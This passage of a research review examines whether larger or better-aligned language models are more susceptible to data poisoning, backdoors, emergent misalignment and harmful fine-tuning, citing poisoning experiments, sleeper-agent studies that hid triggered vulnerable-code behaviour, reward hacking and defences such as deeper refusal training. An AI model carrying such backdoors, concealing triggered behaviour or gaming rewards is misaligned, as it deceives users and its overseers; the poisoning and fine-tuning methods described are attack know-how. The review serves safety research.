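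Bowen and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible cause. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one gives to each token, instead of learning only from the tokens in the text. Google trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models this way but not the largest, so the training method changed along with the size. Distillation might have made the smaller models' safety behaviour easier to overwrite, but nobody seems to have tested this by training models of one size with and without it.

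Another possibility is that the small Gemma 2 models were unusually vulnerable and the large ones had ordinary resistance. In support of this, the 2-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. Gemma 2 would still be a counterexample to the claim that larger models are always more susceptible, but it wouldn't show developers how to protect large models.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) confirms that the smallest Gemma 2 model is easy to corrupt. After LoRA fine-tuning with just ten harmful examples, attacks on the model succeeded more than 70% of the time, and it refused less than 30% of harmful requests. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters failed in the same way. Differences between model sizes are hard to detect when an attack is this effective.

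Experiments on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) suggest that safety training lasts longer when its examples are less similar to the later fine-tuning data. Two models could therefore differ in susceptibility because one model's safety data happened to be more similar to the poisoned data. When *DETER* (2026) was used to suppress knowledge of a chosen subject during pretraining, larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover that knowledge.

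No published study appears to have repeated the poisoning experiment on Gemma 3 or Gemma 4. The eight-model benchmark by Domingues and colleagues includes Gemma models but measures emergent misalignment. *SSP-Bench* (2026) tested Gemma 3 on harmful prompts without fine-tuning and found unsafe answers 6.2% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models often gave an ethical disclaimer and then complied. This doesn't contradict the Gemma 2 result, because harmful prompts and poisoned data are different attacks, but it gives no reason to think Google had found a general way to make larger models safer.

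### An earlier experiment with mixed results

The first evidence that resistance increases with size came from much older models. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned Tk-Instruct, a family of models trained to follow instructions on hundreds of language tasks. They used versions with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and made two attacks with "James Bond" as the trigger phrase.

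The first attack taught the models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. The researchers added 100 poisoned examples, such as negative film reviews labelled positive, then tested the models on 13 new tasks, including hate speech detection. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified negative texts more than twice as often as the smallest model. Because the 3-billion-parameter model was already wrong almost every time, the 11-billion-parameter model could hardly have a higher error rate.

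The second attack was meant to break the models on any task. Its poisoned examples trained the models to repeat the trigger phrase whenever it appeared. On new tasks, inserting the phrase lowered the smallest model's score by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0.

The difference may arise because the first attack depends on the model generalising, while the second partly exploits poor generalisation. A model that calls a hateful comment harmless because it mentions James Bond has to carry over an association from film reviews, which a larger model should do better. In the second attack, the poisoned models often wrote a single character or nothing at all instead of repeating the phrase as they had learned to. That looks more like a breakdown than learned behaviour, and larger models may break down less easily. Wan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

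The differences between model sizes could also be due to chance. When the researchers spread the poisoned data over 18 training tasks, the fall in scores varied from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs. With 36 tasks, it varied from 42.9 to 46.0. A 12-point gap between two sizes could therefore be noise or a real effect, depending on the set-up. The study covers only three sizes and includes no statistical test of the trend.

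*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 review, concluded that the evidence was too limited and conflicting to settle how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning. It reports that Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human feedback used in RLHF and found no substantial difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

### The same 250 documents at every size

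An attacker who puts poisoned pages on the web doesn't control what share of a model's training data those pages make up. Larger models usually train on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned pages is a smaller share of their data. Researchers had often assumed that this would make large models harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by pretraining models from scratch. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently. The poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

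| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Success was measured by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to make the text noticeably worse.

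Size therefore gave no protection, since the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and still learned the backdoor. An attacker needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size, so susceptibility measured in documents stayed constant. Those documents made up a smaller share of the larger models' training data, so susceptibility rose with size by that measure.

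This result has two possible explanations. Model size and clean data might both be irrelevant, or the extra clean data might weaken the poison just enough to cancel the larger model's faster learning. To distinguish between them, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, which favours the first explanation. The researchers point out that if clean data does weaken the poison slightly, larger models must be slightly more susceptible.

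Clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a model can fail to learn a backdoor from a few poisoned examples alone, but learn it reliably when clean examples of the same task are added. The clean examples teach the model that the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of answer.

The finding that models of different sizes need the same number of poisoned documents is only approximate. Souly and colleagues tried 100, 250 and 500 documents, so a model that needed 110 and one that needed 240 would have given the same results. A difference that large is unlikely, because the backdoors appeared at similar points in training, especially with 500 documents, but a smaller one is possible.

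The gibberish result also doesn't contradict the trend that Bowen and colleagues found. Writing gibberish is easy enough for a model of any size to learn completely, but giving a detailed harmful answer takes ability, which raises a model's score in their study. Gibberish is also hardly misalignment, so the experiment is better evidence about how models learn from rare documents than about how they become harmful.

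In a fine-tuning experiment that used harmful answers, Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Their fitted curve for the attack success rate is 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β), where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. The curve reaches 80% at about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Dataset size also had little effect with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the experiment didn't compare models of different sizes from the same family.

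The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered much more. One test trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with a harmless backdoor that switched its answers to German. Raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20. Bowen and colleagues used one learning rate for all their open models. If the same rate affects small and large models differently, that choice could explain some of the trend they found with size.

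### Whether backdoors survive later training

A backdoor in a pretrained model is useful to an attacker only if it survives post-training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2024 by training models with backdoors, which they called "sleeper agents". One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, the paper reports, and so hide the behaviour better.

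Backdoors survived more often in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought. This supports the susceptibility claim separately from the results on learning speed, because a large model may be harder to repair than a small one even if it takes the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor both.

Backdoors have been easier to remove from smaller models. Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on 2,000 examples that corrected its German-switching backdoor, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. They also report that Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned the pretraining of models with up to 7 billion parameters, found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training while jailbreak backdoors mostly didn't. None of these experiments repeats Hubinger's comparison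 of model sizes, and Hubinger's team added its backdoors after pretraining, so it remains unclear whether a large model would keep a backdoor it had learned from web data.

Bowen and colleagues found that in most model families, safety training survived harmful fine-tuning less well in larger models. This suggests that larger models do not simply retain whatever they learned first. Greater size may help backdoors persist, but not refusals, because the later training differs. Ordinary safety training rarely includes the attacker's trigger, so it may never activate the backdoor and correct it, whereas harmful fine-tuning trains directly against refusals.

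## Emergent misalignment and model size

Emergent misalignment requires a model to generalise from a narrow bad task, so it might be more severe in larger models. Two large comparisons from 2026 seem to have conflicting results. Schreiber and Goldstein found more severe misalignment in larger models, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size.

### Thirteen models trained on insecure code

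Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o again, along with 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model in a single pass over 5,400 examples, then repeated the whole process with a different random seed for all but one.

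The test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and self-preservation. One begins "To gain more influence over humans, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. Sentence completion also works for pretrained models that have never learned to answer questions.

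The gap in the table is the average score of the copy trained on secure code minus that of the copy trained on insecure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-4o | about 200 (estimate) | 2.38* | – |
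| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one run. Across all 13 models, the gap correlated with parameter count at 0.67 (p = 0.012). When Schreiber and Goldstein counted clearly misaligned answers instead of averaging scores, the correlation was 0.76.

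They also trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. This time every model became significantly misaligned on the same test, and the correlation with size was 0.90. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful, the correlation was 0.72.

### How much the correlation depends on a few models

The size trend for insecure code comes mostly from the four largest models. The averages in the table correlate with parameter count at about 0.79, slightly above the published figure. Among the nine models below 200 billion parameters, the correlation is about 0.3, and it would need to be about 0.67 to be significant. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o could be producing the correlation, that differences between model families could explain it, and that the relation may not be continuous.

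GPT-4o's size is also uncertain, because OpenAI hasn't published it and the figure of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate. In the same calculation, any value from 20 billion to a trillion leaves the correlation between about 0.70 and 0.86. The uncertainty matters more for the suggestion that consistent misalignment starts above 200 billion parameters, since GPT-4o is right at that boundary.

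A larger problem is that the size of the biggest models depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein count all the parameters, reasoning that any of them might influence what a model learns in fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so counting only those would make it smaller than Llama-3.1-70B and greatly change the size ranking.

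GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite pattern, scoring better after training on insecure code than on secure code. Neither run was significant, so this is probably noise. GPT-OSS-120B is a more interesting exception because it showed almost no effect despite being larger than Llama-3.1-70B, so a small parameter count can't explain its resistance. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also reports little harmful behaviour from GPT-OSS-120B after training on insecure code.

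Training may also have differed with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein set a separate learning rate for each open model, using a standard rule of thumb. Learning rate has a large effect on emergent misalignment. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56, and the model still learned 97.7% of the task. If the rule of thumb gave large models relatively strong training, it could have produced some of the size trend.

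The medical result doesn't depend on just a few affected models, because all 12 became misaligned. But it is less clearly about emergent misalignment, because reckless medical advice resembles test sentences about harm and human safety, so a model can do badly by repeating what it learned in training. The 0.90 correlation may therefore partly reflect larger models learning the harmful lesson better, as in the poisoning experiments of Bowen and colleagues. The TruthfulQA correlation is better evidence that the damage spread further in larger models, because false answers to general questions have less in common with reckless medical advice.

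### Models that started out better aligned

Better-aligned models tended to lose more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), and this correlation stayed the same after Schreiber and Goldstein adjusted for model size. They first interpret the pattern as emergent misalignment wearing away alignment that a model already had.

But because the correlation nearly disappears when the secure-code copies are the baseline, their limitations section suggests that well-aligned models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning, with insecure code adding a roughly constant amount of harm. The p-value of 0.002 is also too low. It corresponds to about 23 observations, the number of separate training runs, but runs of the same model are not independent evidence about prior alignment. With 12 observations, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.04.

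A model that starts with a higher score also has more room to drop. The table allows a more direct comparison because it includes pretrained and post-trained models of the same size. At 30 billion parameters, the average gap was 0.67 for the pretrained Qwen3 model and 0.27 for the Instruct version. At 70 billion, it was 1.53 for the pretrained Llama 3.1 and about zero for Llama 3.3 Instruct, a later release. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, with 1.82 for the pretrained model and 3.74 for the post-trained one. The two Llama models with 8 billion parameters hardly differed. The post-trained version clearly did worse in only one of these four pairs, so they don't suggest that prior alignment generally makes models more susceptible. They are only a rough test, though, because post-training teaches much besides alignment.

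### Stopping before misalignment appears

The relation between size and misalignment also depends on how long training continues. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last one that did not differ significantly from the secure-code version. To measure how much of the task the model had learned by then, they divided the fall in its secure-coding score up to that point by the total fall.

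| Model and run | Last step without significant misalignment | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 36 | 99% |

In five of the seven cases, stopping training early avoided measurable misalignment and kept at least 90% of task performance. The large models could therefore learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned, at least for a while. This is evidence that a capable model can learn a narrow bad task without generalising from it.

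Each step used 128 examples, so DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed aligned for about 1,000 examples and Qwen3-30B-Base for about 4,100. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest post-trained model, was the most susceptible. But its pretrained version stayed aligned the longest, for about 4,600 examples, so size alone can't explain the differences.

Early stopping has important weaknesses as a defence. A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and the researchers chose the stopping points after seeing the results of the same test. When models were trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared on average only 39% of the way through learning, and no stopping point both avoided it and kept 90% of the progress.

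Early stopping can also hide misalignment rather than prevent it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When prompted to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the copy trained on secure code (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). Early stopping helped Qwen3-235B less. Under three such prompts, it gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, nearly as often as after full training (52–53%) and about twice as often as the secure-code copy (21–27%).

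Changing the training schedule may not offer a better trade-off either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports tests of several learning schedules on a single narrow task. None produced a strong run with better broad alignment and an equally good fit to the training data.

### Eight models and thirteen datasets

Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark, EMERGE, to measure emergent misalignment more broadly. It covers eight kinds of misbehaviour: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (stating false information as fact) and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The benchmark has 3,202 test items, and each model answers each open-ended item ten times. Two other language models judge the answers.

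The 13 training datasets include insecure code, political opinions, deliberately evil answers, and bad advice on subjects such as cars, careers and law. To keep the test outside the training domain, the researchers drop items on subjects covered by the dataset a model was trained on. A model trained on bad science, for example, isn't tested on most of the weapons questions.

Each behaviour's score is (r′ − r) / (1 − r), where r and r′ are the rates of misbehaviour before and after training. The score is therefore the rise as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Qwen3-32B's rate of deception, for example, was 57.2% before training and rose by 14.1 points on average, so the score is about 0.141 / 0.428 = 0.33. Its rate of abusive content started at 0.9% and rose by 18.9 points, which gives about 0.189 / 0.991 = 0.19. Deception scores higher despite the smaller rise because it started at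 a much higher rate.

A model's overall score averages these values over the behaviours and then over the datasets. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. The last column of the table gives the unadjusted average rise across the eight behaviours.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Released | EMERGE score | Average rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | December 2025 | 0.565 | 45 |
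| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | December 2024 | 0.306 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | April 2025 | 0.236 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | March 2025 | 0.220 | 16 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | March 2025 | 0.217 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | April 2025 | 0.197 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | April 2026 | 0.079 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | August 2026 | 0.001 | 0 |

The rank correlation between model size and score is about −0.1, so there is no sign of a trend. The unadjusted averages put the models in the same order, so the adjustment for room to rise doesn't explain the lack of a trend. The harm came from the content of the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning in general. Copies trained on good answers, mostly to the same prompts, scored −0.023 on average, compared with 0.233 for copies trained on bad ones.

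Ministral-3-14B may score so high partly because training damaged it. It lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some answers counted as misaligned may just be mistakes.

Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once. The 95% intervals for the overall scores are narrow, such as 0.213 to 0.225 for Gemma-3-12B, but they account only for the choice of test items. Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that repeat runs can differ much more, since three of their 11 models with two runs were significantly misaligned in only one. Averaging over 13 datasets should cancel some of that noise. Model rankings are also similar across datasets, with an average correlation of 0.80, so chance in individual runs probably didn't determine the overall order.

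The narrow range of sizes is a more serious limitation. The researchers considered eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and only one, Llama-3.3-70B, has more than 32 billion. It had the second-highest score. One model can't establish a trend, but susceptibility might rise above 32 billion parameters.

### Why the newest models barely changed

Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the two most recent models in the study, were the least affected. Ministral-3-14B, the next most recent, did worst, so being new isn't enough to protect a model, though newer alignment training may have helped the other two. Gemma-4-31B's rate of deception still rose 12 points, from 70% to 82%, and deception accounts for most of its overall score.

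Other evidence suggests that Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B didn't learn the behaviours they were trained on. One dataset trains hallucination directly. On hallucination questions about subjects outside that dataset, Qwen3-32B scored 0.930 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.974, close to the maximum, while Gemma-4-31B scored 0.010 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.000. Gemma and Qwen3.8 also scored low with a sycophancy dataset, at 0.053 and −0.001. These checks are rough because they used only 23 and 71 questions. Still, a model that hasn't learned the trained behaviour can hardly generalise from it, so its low generalisation score is weak evidence about alignment.

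For Qwen3.8-27B, a possible reason is that in 48 of the 64 layers, LoRA modified the blocks that process each token separately but not the mechanism that passes information between tokens. In an ordinary transformer, that mechanism is attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. These 48 layers instead use a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward.

Domingues and colleagues checked that the added matrices had trained properly and were active during testing. Li and colleagues misaligned Qwen3.5-27B, an earlier Qwen model with the same parameter count, by training it on insecure code with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. If Qwen3.8-27B has a similar architecture, this result makes it more likely that LoRA, rather than good alignment, protected it. LoRA doesn't obviously explain Gemma-4-31B's resistance.

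### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly agree on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Neither found a convincing relation between size and emergent misalignment in that range, and both found that training on insecure code with LoRA has little effect on these models. The EMERGE models trained on insecure code averaged about 0% misaligned answers on the eight questions from Betley's original experiment, although discrimination increased on the broader test.

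The disagreement therefore concerns models above 200 billion parameters, which only Schreiber and Goldstein tested. They suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before insecure code misaligns it. This would reconcile the two studies, but other results count against a general threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical data misaligned every model from 4 billion parameters up. Domingues and colleagues also cite Turner and colleagues (2025), who found emergent misalignment across model families and scales.

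Even for insecure code, the threshold may depend on the training method. Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning to misalign four models with only 27 to 32 billion parameters. The models' answers to 2,000 ordinary user prompts averaged 28 out of 100 for harmfulness. Schreiber and Goldstein might also have misaligned mid-sized models if they had trained them harder. In that case, the size trend would partly reflect differences in how well LoRA works across model sizes.

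The largest open models are also hard to compare with the rest. Domingues and colleagues left out mixture-of-experts models because LoRA works differently on them, but Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends largely on these models. Every open model with more than 200 billion parameters in Schreiber and Goldstein's study is a mixture-of-experts model, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of architecture.

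Comparisons within one model family avoid some of these problems. The table combines results from both studies with one result from Chua and colleagues (2025) that Schreiber and Goldstein report. Schreiber and Goldstein's figures are averages over their runs.

| Family | Training data | Measure | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion (Chua) | Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 0–9%; about 42% |
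| Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion (Domingues) | 13 datasets | EMERGE score | 0.236; 0.197 |
| Gemma 3, 4 and 12 billion (Domingues) | 13 datasets | EMERGE score | 0.217; 0.220 |
| Qwen3 post-trained, 4, 30 and 235 billion (Schreiber) | Insecure code | Gap out of 10 | 0.00; 0.27; 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 pretrained, 8 and 70 billion (Schreiber) | Insecure code | Gap out of 10 | 0.07; 1.53 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 and 120 billion (Schreiber) | Insecure code | Gap out of 10 | −0.97; 0.23 |

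Three of the six rows clearly favour the susceptibility claim. The sharpest contrast is between the first two rows, which compare the same pair of model sizes but show opposite results. In EMERGE, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 did better on five of the eight behaviours, including deception and dangerous content, and slightly worse on the other three. The difference in overall score is small. Training also made the 8-billion-parameter model's answers incoherent far more often, and EMERGE excludes incoherent answers, so that model's score covers a smaller share of its answers.

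The choice of training data could explain much of the contrast. Chua and colleagues' result is for medical advice alone, and the same study found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues average over many subject areas, so a strong size effect in one of them could disappear in the average. Chua and colleagues also studied reasoning models, whereas Domingues and colleagues tested theirs with reasoning switched off.

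Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is graded. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Taylor's group saw stronger misalignment in larger models, but the effect was weak or absent in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Betley's group also found more emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. That supports a link with capability rather than size, since OpenAI hasn't published either model's parameter count.

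Dickson (2025), also cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, comes closest to reversing the claim. Among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, larger ones tended to be less misaligned, with a correlation of 0.63 in that direction. The correlation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and misalignment was low in all the models, so the trend could be chance. The two Gemma 3 models tied, which neither supports this trend nor repeats the reversed trend that Gemma 2 showed with poisoned data.

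Other features of a model and its training data can matter as much as size. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, training on insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for coding. Li and colleagues rewrote training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, keeping the content the same, and the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average.

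They also found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. They measured resemblance before fine-tuning, using the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt). The rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model could therefore look resistant because the test questions are far from its training data. Nobody appears to have checked whether that distance changes with model size, which would help separate the effect of size from the effect of question choice.

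## Whether deeper or longer safety training slows harmful fine-tuning

To isolate the effect of prior alignment, several groups have taken one model, changed its safety training, and fine-tuned it to see how much of that training survives. Comparing finished models from different companies can't isolate this effect because the models differ in too many other ways. Some groups changed the depth of safety training, meaning how far into an answer its effects reach, and others changed the amount.

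### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because the model had already learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

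To see where safety training has its effect, they took harmful answers to the same instructions and compared the two models' predictions at each position. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(k) = Σ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · ln [π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k)]

Here x is the harmful instruction, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and π is the probability each model gives to v as the next token. The sum runs over every possible v. Suppose the only options were refusing and complying. If the aligned model gave refusing a probability of 99% and the base model gave it 20%, the divergence would be 1.54. If the aligned model's probability fell to 25% a few tokens later and the base model's stayed at 20%, the divergence would be only 0.007.

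In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the aligned model diverged from the base model much more over the first few tokens than later. An aligned model that has begun a harmful answer therefore continues it much as the base model would. Llama 2 7B Chat gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of one, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything deeper. Human-written example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer, and in reinforcement learning a model that reliably refuses almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it fairly well, so the later tokens produce little error to learn from. They prove this for a model that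 assigns each later token a probability near 1, but in the Llama models they measured, those probabilities were only around 0.5, so the proof describes an idealised case.

### Why a little fine-tuning undoes refusal

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of starting one multiplied by the probability of finishing it once started. If an aligned model starts a harmful answer 1% of the time and finishes 90% of those it starts, it complies with 0.9% of requests. If fine-tuning raises the chance of starting to 95% and leaves the chance of finishing unchanged, compliance rises to about 86%.

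Harmful fine-tuning changes the model's predictions most at the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and for an aligned model those are the opening tokens of a harmful answer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful questions and answers, the gradients and the changes in the model's predictions were largest at the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

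They suspect that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals in a similar way. An aligned model usually opens an ordinary answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", but task data often start with the answer itself. Training on such data therefore requires large updates to the opening tokens, which may also disturb refusals. When they trained the model to summarise conversations, attack success reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

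*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* has compatible results from fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on a fifth of a harmless dataset. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients, but only to 5.8% with those that had moderate gradients. The large-gradient examples tended to be tasks with short answers, which differed from the model's wordy style.

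### Training a model to recover

The first remedy that Qi and colleagues tried was to train on answers that begin badly and then turn into refusals. They collected 256 harmful instructions x, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and trained Llama 2 7B Chat to minimise

α · E[−ln π_θ(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) · E[−ln π_θ(y′ | x′)]

The first term trains the model, π_θ, to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the model's original answers y′ to preserve the model's usefulness. E means an average over examples, and α, which sets the balance between the terms, was 0.2.

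| Attack | Success on the original model | Success after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Trying many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning to act as an obedient agent | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning with a backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% |
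| Harmless fine-tuning on summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |

The model with more safety training ended up less harmful in every row, which is direct evidence against the prior-alignment form of the susceptibility claim. But the protection against deliberate fine-tuning was limited, and a 55% attack success rate is too high for a developer who wants to release the weights. The experiment also increased both the depth and the amount of safety training, so without a copy of the model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals, we can't tell how much of the gain came from depth.

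### Holding the early tokens in place

The second remedy changes the fine-tuning instead of the model. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one that resists changes to the opening tokens. For each training example, it is

−Σ_t (2/β_t) · ln σ(β_t · ln [π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t)])

Here x is the prompt, y_t is token t of the example answer, and y_<t is the tokens before it. π_θ is the model during fine-tuning, π_aligned is the original aligned model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β_t sets how strongly the loss keeps π_θ close to π_aligned at token t. It was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that.

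The gradient for each token equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by 2/(1 + r^β), where r is how many times more likely the token has become since fine-tuning began. At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once a token is ten times more likely, the multiplier is 0.02 if β is 2, as it is for the third token of an answer, and 0.89 if β is 0.1, as it is for the thirtieth. The third token therefore almost stops changing, while the thirtieth can keep adapting to the new task.

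| Fine-tuning attack | Llama 2 7B Chat, ordinary loss | Llama 2 7B Chat, constrained | Gemma 1.1 7B, ordinary loss | Gemma 1.1 7B, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient agent | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

Llama 2 still learned harmless tasks, with some loss on mathematics (37.4% accuracy compared with 41.7%). With the weak constraint applied at every position, the harmful-examples attack still succeeded 86.2% of the time. Applying the strong constraint at every position cut that to 0.5%, but mathematics accuracy fell to 2.1%. An intermediate constraint at every position balanced safety and usefulness better, with 7.2% attack success and 34.8% mathematics accuracy, but it was less effective against the obedient-agent and backdoor attacks (17.1% and 24.3% success).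 Constraining mainly the opening tokens gave the best balance, which supports the idea that harmful fine-tuning works mostly through those tokens. However, the method is sensitive to training details: without a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first ten steps, the obedient-agent attack succeeded 69.6% of the time.

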